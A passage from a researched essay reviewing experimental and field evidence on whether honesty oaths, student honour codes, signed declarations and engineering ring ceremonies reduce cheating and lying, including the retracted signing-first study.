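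The students also rated their happiness on a seven-point scale at the end. Among those under oath, liars' median rating was one point lower than truth-tellers', for both kinds of lie. Without the oath, the difference was not significant. This suggests that breaking an oath is unpleasant, but only nine senders under oath told the harmful lie, and people who were already unhappy may have been more inclined to lie.

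### Larger samples and smaller effects

Two years later, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test, reported in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*. It included seven online studies with 7,566 people in the UK, the US and Mexico. They registered their main analyses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results.

In some of the studies, participants rolled a die. In others, they silently chose one of six shapes, learned how much money each shape was worth, and then reported which one they had chosen. Participants in the oath groups first typed a promise that their information was true. They could skip this step, but in every study at least 94% of those in the final sample typed the promise.

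Together, the studies gave an odds ratio of 0.79, meaning that participants who took an oath had about 21% lower odds of reporting a number above any given level than those who did not. This does not mean there were 21% fewer liars, because researchers cannot count liars in a private task. The effect was about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly half the 0.24 found in an earlier review of oath experiments. That review also found signs that journals published successful studies more often than unsuccessful ones.

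An effect of 0.13 is larger than it sounds, because much of the variation in these reports comes from luck rather than lying. In one study, the average report was 4.38 without the oath and 4.15 with it. Honest reports would average 3.5, so the oath removed about a quarter of the excess. In another, participants rolled twice and earned money only if the two numbers matched, which should happen 17% of the time. Participants reported a match 32% of the time without the oath and 27% with it, so the oath removed about a third of the excess.

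One study went in the opposite direction, with sworn participants reporting an average of 4.69 and unsworn participants 4.64. Zickfeld and colleagues mention that oaths can provoke defiance, but chance is a more likely explanation. Each person in that study made only one report, the researchers stopped at about half their planned maximum sample, and the results of the seven studies did not differ significantly from one another.

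The oath had less effect when participants had a partner who stood to gain from a lie. In the matching game, pairs who were paid only if both reported the same number reported matches 37% of the time without the oath and 36% with it. Across all seven studies, the oath's odds ratio was about 0.88 among people with a partner, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

This result is worrying for the professions, where people who have sworn an oath usually work with others. A promise to the public may be hard to keep when keeping it would hurt a colleague. This may have been true for the American physicians who failed to report incompetent colleagues.

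### Which wordings worked

Researchers had used many different oaths, and differences in wording might have explained some of the disagreement between their results. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues therefore compared 21 oaths in a single experiment with 21,506 people in the UK and the US (*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, 2025). A panel of 44 researchers proposed and selected the oaths.

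Participants earned money by completing a sorting task quickly, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. They could lie without consequences. Among the 953 people who took no oath, 31.3% were dishonest and 22% of the tax went unpaid, according to Scientific American. The most effective oath reduced these figures to 18.5% and 11.6%.

The researchers measured compliance as the percentage of income that people declared. On average, the oaths raised compliance by 3.9 percentage points. Ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically significant effect, of between 4.5 and 8.5 points.

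| What the oath stressed | Example of the wording | Effect on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The exact behaviour | "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | Largest |
| The rule | "misreporting is forbidden in this study" | Next largest |
| Honesty as all or nothing | "either the reporting is honest or it is not" | Modest |
| What other people think | "most people agree that reporting honestly is the right thing to do" | Modest |
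| Social bonds | "To earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | Not significant |
| Self-image | "I am an honest person" | Not significant |

The eleven oaths without a significant effect may still have raised compliance slightly. If the groups were about the same size, the reported averages imply a mean increase of between zero and three points for these eleven. The figure for the best oath is probably a little too high, because the highest of 21 results is likely to reflect some luck as well as good wording.

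A specific oath may work because it leaves less room for excuses. Someone who promises to be honest can round down their income and still feel honest, but this is harder after promising to report that income truthfully. In an earlier experiment, Jacquemet and colleagues found that the oath's effect also depended on how the instructions described the choice. The oath cut harmful lies from 35.7% to 16.7% when the instructions called a false message a lie, but only from 41.7% to 36.7% when they used neutral language.

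Many professional oaths resemble the weaker wordings. Dutch bankers promise to try to maintain trust in the financial sector, much like the appeal to fellow citizens' trust. A promise never to recommend a loan to a customer who has enough savings would be closer to the wording that worked best, but an oath for a whole career cannot list every such case. The antibiotic letters that American doctors signed did not have this problem because they covered only one decision.

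The comparison may understate the effect of oaths about character, because participants in the tax game swore alone at a computer. IESE Business School, where one of the researchers works, suggests that moral and social appeals might be better suited to public declarations. Most professional oaths are public, but this experiment did not test that idea.

An oath was more effective when people took it just before declaring their income than when they took it at the start of the experiment, before the sorting task. Retyping the oath instead of ticking a box made no difference on average, though it strengthened two of the oaths, including the most effective one.

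Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best, although the experts' forecasts were more accurate. Dutch regulators had similarly greatly overestimated the effect of a customer's question about the bankers' oath. A committee drafting a professional oath would therefore benefit from testing several versions, which costs little.

### Lies that nobody can prove

Most of these experiments show that an oath works but not why. Kingsuwankul and colleagues designed a game to find out. An adviser sees three cards, each with a 50% chance of having a star, and tells an investor how many stars there are. The investor can keep 100 tokens or stake them on one of the cards, drawn at random. A star pays 300 tokens and a blank pays 30. The adviser earns 230 tokens if the investor invests and 30 otherwise, whatever the card shows, so an adviser who sees few stars has a reason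 to exaggerate. Participants played 18 rounds and changed partners between rounds.

An adviser who falsely claims three stars can be caught if a blank card turns up, but one who falsely claims two stars is safe, because a set with two stars also contains a blank and either result fits the claim. Much bad advice in medicine or finance is like the second lie, since a poor outcome could always have been bad luck.

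In this experiment, a private oath that investors knew nothing about raised the share of advisers who were always truthful from about 9% to 40%. All advisers had instructions to announce the number of stars, so this is one of the few direct comparisons between a rule and a sworn promise to keep it. But some of the difference may come from wording, because the oath mentioned honesty and truth, while the instructions only covered what to announce.

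The private oath reduced lies that a blank card could expose by a larger proportion than lies that no card could expose. Advisers with fewer than three stars claimed three 25.2% of the time without the oath and 9.6% with it, a fall of 62%. When advisers could tell a lie that no card could expose, they did so 57.4% of the time without the oath and 37.9% with it, a fall of 34%. Advisers gave up money by not falsely claiming three stars, because investors were more likely to invest when told of three stars than of two.

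Kingsuwankul and colleagues tested whether advisers were afraid of what the researchers would think. They ran a version in which an outsider who knew nothing about the experiment handed out the payments in envelopes, so nobody could connect a lie with a name. In this version 38.7% of advisers were always truthful, almost the same share as before. In a questionnaire, truthful advisers most often gave their honour or character as the reason, with about 42% of those who answered mentioning it.

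Kingsuwankul and colleagues conclude that people under oath answer to an "internal judge" and avoid creating proof of their own guilt. The researchers compare a sworn liar to a driver who knows he has scraped a parked car but leaves without looking at the damage.

Part of the argument rests on the advisers who still lied after swearing an oath. Under the private oath, they told the provable lie 15.9% of the time, compared with 27.8% for liars who had not sworn, while their use of the unprovable lie hardly changed. This difference may reflect a selection effect, because the oath had turned about 30% of advisers into consistent truth-tellers, and so the remaining liars were a different sort of group from the liars without an oath. The figures for all advisers avoid this problem, and they also show that provable lies fell more than unprovable ones.

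Jacquemet and others found a similar result in another experiment, *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* (2021), in which online workers reported how many heads they got in ten coin tosses. Ten heads should come up about once in a thousand attempts, but 17.8% of workers who had not taken an oath reported it, compared with 12.9% of those who had. When the researchers excluded everyone who reported ten heads, they could no longer detect any effect of the oath.

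If professional oaths work the same way, they will prevent forged signatures better than they prevent bad recommendations that a banker can defend. Publicizing the oath may help prevent such recommendations. When investors knew that advisers had sworn, the rate of unprovable lies fell to 13.8%, less than a quarter of the original rate.

### Whether listeners trust someone who has sworn

The same experiment tested whether the oath made investors trust advisers more. Every adviser in the oath groups had to swear, so investors could not use the oath to tell which advisers were honest by nature. It could still have been a reason to trust all of them, because people who had sworn lied much less.

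To separate the effect of knowing about the oath from the effect of the honesty it produced, Kingsuwankul and colleagues showed new investors announcements from earlier sessions. One group saw announcements from mostly truthful sworn advisers but did not know about the oath. Another group knew about the oath but saw announcements chosen to be as unreliable as those of unsworn advisers. The researchers reported how often each group invested in the last nine rounds.

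| What investors knew and met | Invested after a claim of two stars | Invested after a claim of three stars |
|---|---|---|
| Knew of the oath, mostly honest advisers | 82.8% | 97.2% |
| Did not know of it, mostly honest advisers | 84.7% | 95.2% |
| Knew of the oath, mostly dishonest advisers | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| No oath, mostly dishonest advisers | 65.9% | 76.1% |

By this stage the investors were going by experience, and knowing of the oath made little difference.

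The first round is a better test of the oath as a signal, because investors had no experience to draw on. The versions of the paper differ on this round. In the July 2025 version, Kingsuwankul and colleagues compared the two groups that saw old announcements, found no significant difference in how they responded, and concluded that knowing about an oath does not necessarily affect how people behave at first.

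In the March 2026 version, they combined all 155 investors who knew of an oath and compared them with all 301 who did not. After a claim of three stars, 95.3% of those who knew invested, compared with 78.9% of the rest. After a claim of two stars, the figures were almost the same, at 88.9% and 90.4%. They now argue that investors see an oath as binding only when the speaker "has no room to hide".

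Both versions use the same 757 participants, so the later result is a new analysis, not a replication. Combining the groups makes it easier to detect a real effect, which the earlier comparison could have missed. But only 109 investors heard a claim of three stars in the first round, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That is weak evidence given that the researchers had already analysed the same data another way.

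Investing is also an imperfect measure of trust in this game. Someone who ignores the adviser has an even chance of drawing a star, so investing is worth 165 tokens on average, compared with 100 for keeping the money. About 90% of investors who did not know of an oath already invested after hearing of two stars, so an oath could not have raised the figure much.

The results suggest that an oath is at best a signal for first meetings, and perhaps only for bold claims. Investors could correct their first impressions because they saw a star or a blank after every round. Patients and bank customers often get no such feedback, so a profession's oath could stay credible for years whether or not its members deserve trust.

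The public oath moved income from advisers to investors. Under the oath, investors' average earnings rose from 149.7 to 159.9 tokens a round, while advisers' fell from 161.6 to 143.9. An adviser who cared only about money would therefore not have volunteered for a group in which everyone had to swear. Total earnings also fell, because investors who learned the truth usually turned down one-star sets, even though investing in such a set is worth 120 tokens on average.

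Outside the laboratory, even fewer people may know of an oath than surveys suggest. After their Dutch survey about the bankers' oath, Kingsuwankul and colleagues ran a similar one in France, which has no such oath. There, 28% of respondents believed that bankers had to take one, so some of the Dutch respondents who answered correctly may have been guessing.

### From minutes to careers

Participants in these experiments make their promise and face temptation within about an hour, so the results don't show how a promise made at 25 affects a doctor or banker at 50. In the tax game, moving the oath from just before the declaration to the start of the session weakened its effect. But advisers in the card game were as honest in the later rounds as in the early ones, so an oath's effect does not always wear off within minutes, as the effect of the reminder to Munich medical students seemed to.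 Kingsuwankul and colleagues also list an experiment by Koessler and others on contributions to a common fund, in which the effect of a voluntary oath faded faster than that of a compulsory one.

The sums were small too. The French business students received about €12 on average, and the harmful lie gained them 30 cents, so it was easy to keep their word. A banker with a sales target may have a bonus or a promotion at stake. In the Philippines, voters who promised not to sell their votes broke that promise more often where the payments were larger.

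In most of the experiments, participants also dealt with strangers they would never meet again, and they had no employer who might profit from a lie or hold honesty against them. The oath was weakest in the studies with partners, which come closest to a workplace. But laboratory experiments may also understate what an oath can do, since they leave out the ceremony, the colleagues who swore the same words and any penalty for breaking the oath.

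The tax game may be more realistic than it looks. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, which used the game to compare people with AI systems, notes that researchers have relied on it for over forty years and that behaviour in it corresponds well to real tax compliance. This supports the game as a measure of honesty about tax, but does not show that an oath would have the same effect on a real tax return.

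Field evidence is less encouraging. Zickfeld and colleagues (2023) describe earlier field studies as giving mixed or no support to the idea that such commitments increase honesty. Attempts to reduce cheating by having people sign at the top of a form have failed. Kingsuwankul and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cagala and others in which a commitment to honesty doubled cheating in an exam. The audit of Dutch bankers had a better result, but it tested a reminder rather than the oath itself.

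In early 2025 the behavioural economist Shaul Shalvi, who was not involved in the 21-oath experiment, told Scientific American that researchers should next find out which effects hold up in different cultures and in the field before proposing trials to policymakers. Zickfeld's team was discussing a field test with a local hospital, to see whether patients who swear an oath are more likely to return borrowed equipment.

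## Student honour codes and the signature experiments

For well over a century, students at some American colleges have promised not to cheat in examinations that count towards their degrees. Their classmates make the same promise, and anyone who breaks it can be expelled. Most laboratory experiments on oaths leave out both the classmates and the penalty. But colleges with honour codes differ from other colleges in many ways, so it is hard to tell how much the promise itself affects cheating.

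### How a traditional honour code works

The University of Virginia has had an honour system since 1842. Its students sign a pledge on their graded work: "On my honor as a student, I have neither given nor received aid". In a traditional honour system, nobody supervises examinations. Students who see cheating are supposed to report it, and a court of students hears each case. In the strictest systems, failing to report it is also an offence. Cadets at the US Military Academy, for instance, promise not to tolerate anyone who lies, cheats or steals. For most of the Virginia system's history, expulsion was the only penalty, but in 2022 students voted to replace it with a suspension.

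An honour code of this kind is both a set of rules and a pledge to keep them. Enrolled students can hardly refuse to sign, but applicants who dislike the system can go elsewhere, so the code could sort people before they arrive. The direction of that sorting is unclear, because the threat of expulsion should deter people who plan to cheat, while unsupervised examinations should attract them.

Students are well placed to notice a classmate breaking an honour code, for example by reading notes under the desk, whereas patients often cannot recognise bad treatment. Whether the code has any force therefore depends largely on whether students are willing to report what they see.

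### Less cheating at colleges with codes

In 1964 the sociologist William Bowers reported that students at American colleges with honour codes cheated less than students elsewhere. Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 colleges in the 1990–91 academic year and published the results in 1993. Students at colleges with codes again admitted to less cheating. McCabe repeated the survey in 1995 and 1999, by which time it had covered more than 12,000 students on 48 campuses. Serious cheating on tests was typically a third to a half lower at colleges with codes, and serious cheating on written work was a quarter to a third lower.

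McCabe also asked students what they would do if they saw someone cheating in a major test, and Kansas State University's *Student Academic Dishonesty Survey Preliminary Report* gives their answers.

| Response to seeing cheating | Another student, code | Another student, no code | A friend, code | A friend, no code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the cheater | 30% | 13% | 6% | 2% |
| Ask the cheater to confess | 17% | 6% | 23% | 10% |
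| Express disapproval informally | 14% | 21% | 50% | 56% |
| Mention it to other students | 21% | 33% | 3% | 7% |
| Ignore it | 16% | 26% | 16% | 23% |

At colleges with codes, 47% of students said they would report the cheater or ask for a confession, compared with 19% elsewhere. If they do as they say, cheaters run a considerably greater risk at colleges with codes. But even there, only 6% would report a friend. The American physicians who failed to report incompetent colleagues showed the same reluctance.

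The pledge is only one possible reason for the lower rates of cheating. Another is a selection effect, since people who care about honesty may prefer a college where their classmates have promised to be honest. Many of the colleges with traditional codes are also small, private and selective, and students who know one another may cheat less whether or not they have signed a pledge.

Campus culture probably matters a great deal. In McCabe and Treviño's survey, the best predictor of whether students cheated was how much they thought their classmates cheated. McCabe told a student forum that students often take their cue from how others behave, and that cheating is more likely where they think the penalties are mild, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Prof offers insight on cheating* (1993). A college with little cheating may therefore keep it low for decades, and people may credit the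 pledge for an effect of the culture. Defenders of codes could answer that the pledge helped to create that culture.

Enforcement differs too. The Observer's *Research examines cheating* (2005) describes a survey in which about 80% of teachers had seen or suspected cheating, but 57% said they had never reported any. McCabe thought a code does no good unless the college explains its importance to students, and that students under pressure may cheat if teachers don't appear to support the code.

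The surveys also rely on students to admit cheating. Someone who has signed a pledge may be less willing to admit breaking it, even anonymously, which would make codes look more effective than they are. A better test would be a difference-in-differences study of colleges that adopt or abandon a code, with copying measured directly from examination papers. Even this could not separate the effect of the pledge from that of the student court that came with it.

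### A reminder of the Ten Commandments

Experiments seemed able to isolate the moral part of a code. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed that most people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. If they are right, reminding people of moral standards just before they are tempted should reduce cheating, because it makes excuses harder to believe.

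Researchers gave 229 students four minutes to solve up to 20 puzzles, each requiring them to find two numbers that add up to exactly 10. Two participants, drawn at random, would receive $10 for each puzzle they reported solving. Half of the students tore out the puzzle sheet and kept it, so nobody could check their reports. Before starting, some students wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and others listed ten books they had read in high school. Among students who could cheat, those who had listed books reported solving 4.22 puzzles and those who had recalled the Commandments reported 2.77. Students who could not cheat solved about 3.1 with either task. Recalling the Commandments seemed to have eliminated cheating.

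In another experiment in the same paper, students signed a statement that the study fell under their university's honour system. They too reported solving about as many puzzles as students who had no chance to cheat, though at least one of the universities, MIT, had no honour code.

Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the Ten Commandments experiment in 25 laboratories, with materials and advice from the original researchers. Their main analysis covered 4,674 students at 19 of the laboratories, about half of whom had a chance to cheat. Students who could cheat reported solving an average of 0.11 more puzzles after recalling the Commandments than after listing books. The margin of error ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, far from the original reduction of 1.45. Results varied between laboratories no more than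 would be expected by chance, and the reminder worked no better where participants were more religious.

One weakness of the replication is that it found little cheating to prevent. Students who had listed books reported solving only 0.15 more puzzles when they could cheat than when they could not, and chance could explain that difference. The original study instead compared the reports of students who could cheat with the number of puzzles the others had verifiably solved. Verschuere and colleagues made the same comparison across all 25 laboratories and found a gap of 0.56 puzzles when students had listed books and 0.83 when they had recalled the Commandments. Although some of this gap may come from students who solved a puzzle but forgot to circle the numbers, recalling the Commandments did not reduce it.

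### Signing at the top of a form

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Mazar, Francesca Gino, Ariely and Max Bazerman published *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*. People usually sign a tax return or insurance form at the end, after they have had the chance to lie. The paper claimed that moving the signature to the beginning would bring ethics to mind when it was needed.

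The paper reported two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. In the laboratory, participants solved puzzles for money and then declared their earnings and travel expenses on an imitation tax form. In the first experiment, 37% of those who signed at the top overstated their earnings, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom and 64% of those who signed nothing. In the field experiment, customers reported their cars' odometer readings. Those who signed at the top appeared to have driven 26,098 miles on average since their previous report, compared with 23,671 for those who signed at the bottom. Higher mileage can mean a higher premium, so the researchers took the larger figure as a sign of honesty.

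The idea was cheap and easy to copy, and governments around the world tried to apply it. Then Bazerman and two colleagues who had not worked on the 2012 paper tried and failed to use it to reduce cheating online. They eventually asked his co-authors on that paper to help them repeat its first laboratory experiment. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with 5,794 people in all.

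The first five studies used dice and word puzzles, and none found a benefit from signing first. In one, people rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the total, which should average 13 if everyone is honest. Those who signed first reported an average of 14.76, and the others 14.48. The sixth study repeated the original design with 1,235 people, more than ten times as many as the original and enough to reliably detect an effect one-seventh the size. It found no significant difference in how many people cheated, how much they overclaimed or what expenses they reported. In the comparison group, 56% cheated, so there was plenty of cheating to prevent, unlike in the Ten Commandments replication.

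Kristal and colleagues also published the insurance data and pointed out that the cars in the two groups already differed by more than 15,000 miles on average before the experiment began. This gap was over six times the supposed effect, and would be almost impossible if customers had been assigned at random.

In August 2021 the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson published an analysis on their blog, Data Colada, concluding that somebody had fabricated the field data. Mileages normally cluster around a typical value, but in these data roughly as many customers had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and almost none had driven more than 50,000. People also tend to round odometer readings to the nearest thousand or so. The first set of readings showed this rounding, but the second did not, as would be expected if a random number generator had produced it. Ariely, who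 had obtained the data from the insurer, denied altering them. The journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, retracted the paper, and Many Co-Authors' *Living #100* dates the retraction notice to 13 September 2021.

In 2023 the same bloggers reported signs of tampering in the first laboratory experiment as well. Harvard, which had investigated that paper and others, revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. Gino denies falsifying data.

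### What the failures refute

The 2020 studies mostly compared two places to put a signature. Everyone in the main comparisons signed, so the results provide little evidence about whether signing is better than not signing. Kristal and colleagues say they make no claim about honour codes, oaths or honesty statements in general. They also mention an unpublished experiment by the original researchers in which people who signed first were more honest than people who signed nothing, but those researchers now question even their published laboratory results.

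The 2018 replication tested one religious reminder. Students who list the Commandments do not promise to keep them, and may not think of them as rules about puzzles. Mazar and colleagues' experiment with the honour statement is more relevant to professional oaths, but the replication did not repeat it. Verschuere and colleagues suggest that later researchers test honour pledges. The honour-statement result is not a good reason to believe that pledges work, because it came from the same paper as the Commandments experiment and used a similar task.

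The larger preregistered studies of honesty oaths are better evidence, and they found a small effect. They also found that an oath works better just before a decision, but they compared two moments before participants declared their income. Nobody signed afterwards, so the studies did not test the retracted claim.

### Pledges in real examinations

Students have more to gain from cheating in examinations than participants in most experiments do, and researchers can measure exam cheating without asking students about it. *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2024) compared the multiple-choice answers of undergraduates who sat next to each other with those of students who sat apart. If neighbours gave the same answer to 22 out of 30 questions on average, and students who sat apart to only 20, the extra two would suggest copying, unless neighbours had another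 reason to answer alike, such as having revised together. Under ordinary supervision, at least 7.7% of neighbouring pairs copied.

Some of the students signed a declaration of honesty, and they copied twice as much as the control group. In an earlier version of the paper, Rincke, Cagala and Glogowsky (2019) traced the increase to students of below-average ability. Based on further experiments, the researchers suggested that the declaration had weakened the social norm against cheating. Perhaps students who are suddenly asked to promise honesty conclude that cheating is common. Students at a college with an old honour code are less likely to conclude this, because they sign the pledge every time and expect everyone else to sign it too.

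Other trials have found no harm from such statements but little benefit. Alm, Button and colleagues (2025), in *Do Academic Honesty Statements Work?*, randomly gave some American college students a statement to read and acknowledge before an examination. Their scores did not differ significantly from other students' scores, but scores are not a sensitive measure of cheating. If one student in ten cheats and gains ten marks, a statement that halved cheating would lower the class average by only half a mark, a difference that could easily go undetected in a single examination.

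Klijn, Mdaghri Alaoui and Vorsatz (2022), in *Academic integrity in on-line exams*, measured cheating more directly. During the pandemic, almost 500 students at a Spanish university took an unsupervised examination at home, with the questions in different orders. Students who saw a question later than others did got 7.7% more correct answers and took 18.1% less time, which suggests that students were passing answers on. Halfway through, the researchers reminded some students of the university's code of ethics, and it made no difference. Students who were sharing answers had presumably arranged to do so by then.

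At least one study in a real examination favours the pledge. Fendler, Yates and Godbey, in *Proof that a simple positive approach can reduce student cheating*, found less copying in a class that signed an honour code at the start than in a class that did not. But students in the same class share a teacher and friends, so a difference between two classes could easily come from something other than the signature.

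The wording of a declaration may not matter much. *Commitment Requests Do Not Affect Truth-Telling in Laboratory and Online Experiments* (2023) reports a cheating game in which some declarations appealed to ethics and others mentioned possible sanctions. Neither kind affected how often people told the truth. This result does not necessarily contradict the large oath studies, because an effect as small as the one they found would be hard to detect without thousands of participants.

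### Pledges compared with warnings

*Measuring and Maximizing the Effectiveness of Honor Codes in Online Courses*, by Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues, compared a traditional honour code with a stern warning in an online course with 409 students. The warning, given before the examination, significantly reduced cheating. The honour code had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. The researchers recommend warnings, but finding a significant effect for one and not the other does not establish that the warning was better.

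A threat also has to be believable. *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates* describes a trial in which telling students that their teachers could detect plagiarism had little effect, but telling them that they had been caught and were on a watch list cut later attempts by at least 65%. In *Distance Exams*, Humbert and Lambin likewise warned a random half of the students they had identified as cheaters in earlier exams, and their preliminary results suggest that the warning worked. These students had direct proof that someone was checking, which most students who sign a pledge or read a general warning do not have.

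Reminders can also work without a threat. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2023) put different messages in the booklets of Chinese psychology students taking an unsupervised quiz. EdCentral summarises the results of two randomised trials.

| Message in the booklet | Students | Share who cheated |
|---|---|---|
| *First trial* | | |
| None | 82 | 54.2% |
| Honesty policy, without penalties | 85 | 31.8% |
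| Two real cases and their penalties | 93 | 22.6% |
| *Second trial* | | |
| Penalties only | 128 | 26.6% |
| Penalties and a message of trust | 125 | 24.0% |
| Penalties, trust and honesty policy | 129 | 17.1% |
| Penalties, trust and real cases | 128 | 15.6% |

In the first trial, a plain statement of the policy that did not mention punishment reduced cheating by 22 percentage points. In the second, every student read about penalties, and those who also read the policy or the real cases cheated less, by about 10 points in each case. Differences of that size are near the limit of what can be distinguished from chance with groups this size. Telling students that they were trusted seems to have added little. The trials support showing students the rules just before a test. No student signed anything, but a pledge may do some good simply because it contains the rules.

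This makes the Spanish and German results harder to explain. The Spanish students got their reminder in the middle of the examination, while the Chinese students read theirs before starting. The German students did sign their declaration, and copying rose. A request to sign may irritate students in a way that information does not, but nobody has compared the two in the same examination hall.

### Examinations without a supervisor

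A traditional code also removes the supervisor, which may encourage cheating. In *Effects of Trust and Threat Messaging on Academic Cheating*, a field study of 296 students in four university classes, students in the three unsupervised classes cheated more than those in the supervised class, even though the researchers' messages included an assurance that students were trusted to act with integrity.

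*Effectiveness of Unproctored vs. Teacher-Proctored Exams in Reducing Students' Cheating* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2024) later found the opposite in four preregistered studies. These had the stronger design because they randomly assigned individual students rather than whole classes. *OISE co-led research challenges long-held assumptions about exam supervision and academic integrity* (Perry King, 2024) reports that the studies covered more than 700 students and that cheating was as low as 7.9% without a supervisor, compared with 22.7% with a teacher in the room. Reminders about integrity reduced cheating further in both settings.

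The quality of supervision may explain some of the disagreement. In another trial by the same research group, 68% of students cheated in a supervised examination without a reminder, and 55% still did so with one, according to OISE (2023), the University of Toronto's education institute. Teachers who miss that much cheating do little to deter it, and their presence may suggest to students that honesty is the teacher's job. But Cagala and colleagues found that close monitoring eliminated copying in the German examinations where signing a declaration had doubled it.

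## Codes and ceremonies for engineers and programmers

Most engineering students in Canada finish their degrees by promising in front of their classmates not to pass bad workmanship, and each receives a plain metal ring. No student court hears complaints if they break the promise, as one would at an honour-code college. Many later get a licence, which a regulator can take away. Most programmers have neither the ring nor the licence. The best-known equivalent in their field is a written code of ethics, and researchers have tested whether reading it changes the decisions programmers say they would make.

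### The iron ring

In August 1907, a bridge under construction near Quebec City collapsed and killed 75 workers. The disaster inspired H. E. T. Haultain, an engineering professor in Toronto, to propose a ceremony for new engineers, and in 1923 he asked Rudyard Kipling to write the text. According to Engineers Canada (2025), six graduates took part in the first ceremony, in Montreal in 1925. In *The Calling of an Engineer*, Laughton (2025) told students in Ottawa that more than 500,000 people have since taken part.

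A non-profit company, the Corporation of the Seven Wardens, oversees the voluntary ceremony through 28 local groups. According to its guide, *What is the Corporation of the Seven Wardens Inc*, candidates must have completed an accredited Canadian engineering degree or met the academic requirements for a licence.

In the Iron Ring ceremony, candidates hold an iron chain and pledge, on their honour and "cold iron", that to the best of their knowledge and power they will not tolerate or pass bad workmanship or faulty material. They also promise to take fair wages openly, to guard their reputation honourably and not to belittle colleagues. The pledge is effectively an oath, because it is a solemn personal promise made before witnesses, although EGM Heritage's *Iron Ring Ceremony*, a history page for engineers in Manitoba, describes it as a solemn expression of intent and not an oath.

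The Greek physician asked for ruin if he broke his oath, whereas Canadian engineers ask their mentors and peers to pardon in advance their "assured failures and derelictions". Candidates also say they hope that in moments of temptation or weariness, the memory of the promise and of the people who heard it will return to "aid, comfort and restrain" them. The organisers describe no procedure for hearing a complaint or taking back a ring.

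The ceremony therefore relies on memory and on loyalty to the group. Engineers wear the ring on the little finger of the working hand, where they will see it as they draw or type, so the reminder lasts much longer than a speech at graduation. They may also stop noticing it. In the tax experiment described earlier, an oath worked better just before a decision than at the start of the session. Because engineers wear the ring all the time, it doesn't draw their attention to any particular decision.

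According to a popular legend, the rings are made from the metal of the fallen bridge. The Corporation denies this, and Laughton lists it among common myths. A Canadian company makes the rings under licence. They were originally wrought iron, but most are now stainless steel.

An oath probably would not have saved the bridge, because a promise to reject bad work helps only if the person who makes it can recognise bad work. The task was beyond the ability of the two engineers whose errors of judgment were blamed by the royal commission that investigated the collapse. The commission did not attribute these errors to neglect of duty or a wish to save money.

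### The American version

Engineers in Ohio tried during the 1960s to bring the ceremony to American colleges, but copyright and other obstacles stopped them. They instead founded their own organisation, the Order of the Engineer, which held its first ceremony at Cleveland State University on 4 June 1970, according to the Order's *Our History*. By 2022 it had inducted more than half a million engineers.

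Graduates of accredited programmes, students close to graduation and licensed engineers can join the Order of the Engineer. They pledge to practise with integrity, to take part in "none but honest enterprises" and, when needed, to give their skill "without reservation for the public good", according to the University at Buffalo's *Pledge to Professionalism*. Members pay no dues and attend no meetings. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Order of the Engineer FAQ* calls the promise a contract that engineers make with themselves, and only the engineers themselves enforce it.

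Most American engineers never make the promise. Larson, an engineering dean in California, estimated in *An Unfamiliar Ring* that about 15,000 people a year joined the Order, roughly one for every nine of the more than 140,000 engineering graduates. He explained that most graduates never get the chance to join, perhaps because few of their teachers belong. An applicant's lack of a ring therefore probably tells an employer something about the applicant's college.

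No published study appears to have measured whether either ceremony changes how engineers work. Most engineers in Canada have taken part, so researchers would struggle to find a comparison group there. The American Order would be easier to study because, according to the Order of the Engineer's *New Charter?*, its local sections must send headquarters the full name and induction date of every new member. Researchers could match these names with state licensing boards' disciplinary records and run a difference-in-differences study like the one suggested earlier for medical schools, though it would miss engineers who work without a licence.

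### What the licence adds

Wearing the ring does not affect an engineer's right to practise. In most US states, a candidate for an engineering licence needs an accredited degree and about four years of experience, and must pass two examinations. Canadian provinces also require experience and an examination in law and ethics. A regulator can discipline licensed engineers for negligent work and, in serious cases, bar them from practising, whether or not they wear a ring.

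Most of the screening therefore happens at licensing. Some candidates fail the examinations, some never gain the experience, and a few lose the licence later. The ceremony usually takes place before any of this and is open to everyone who has completed the degree, so a client can learn less about an engineer's competence from the ring than from the licence.

Wearing the ring is probably weak evidence of commitment, because careless engineers have little reason to skip the ceremony. It takes a few hours, they pay only the price of a ring, and nobody will check whether they keep the promise. Those who stay away may just dislike the text. Kipling's original contained Judeo-Christian references, most of which the Corporation later removed, and Engineers Canada reports that some engineers called for a more inclusive ceremony before the Corporation modernised it in 2025.

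As a signal, the iron ring is harder to fake than the Greek oath, because a travelling physician's patients had to take his word that he had sworn. Nobody can legitimately buy a ring without attending the ceremony, and the Corporation has registered trademarks to discourage counterfeits. But a genuine ring shows only that the wearer qualified for the ceremony and attended it.

Licensed engineers also make a narrower promise when they sign and seal a design, as the law requires for many buildings, bridges and similar projects. If a beam fails, investigators can find out who accepted responsibility for it. Each seal covers one design, and the engineer applies it when approving that design. Specific wording and good timing both made oaths more effective in the tax experiment, so the signature may influence engineers partly as a promise. It also exposes them to discipline and lawsuits, and no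 evidence separates the two effects.

### Testing a code of ethics on programmers

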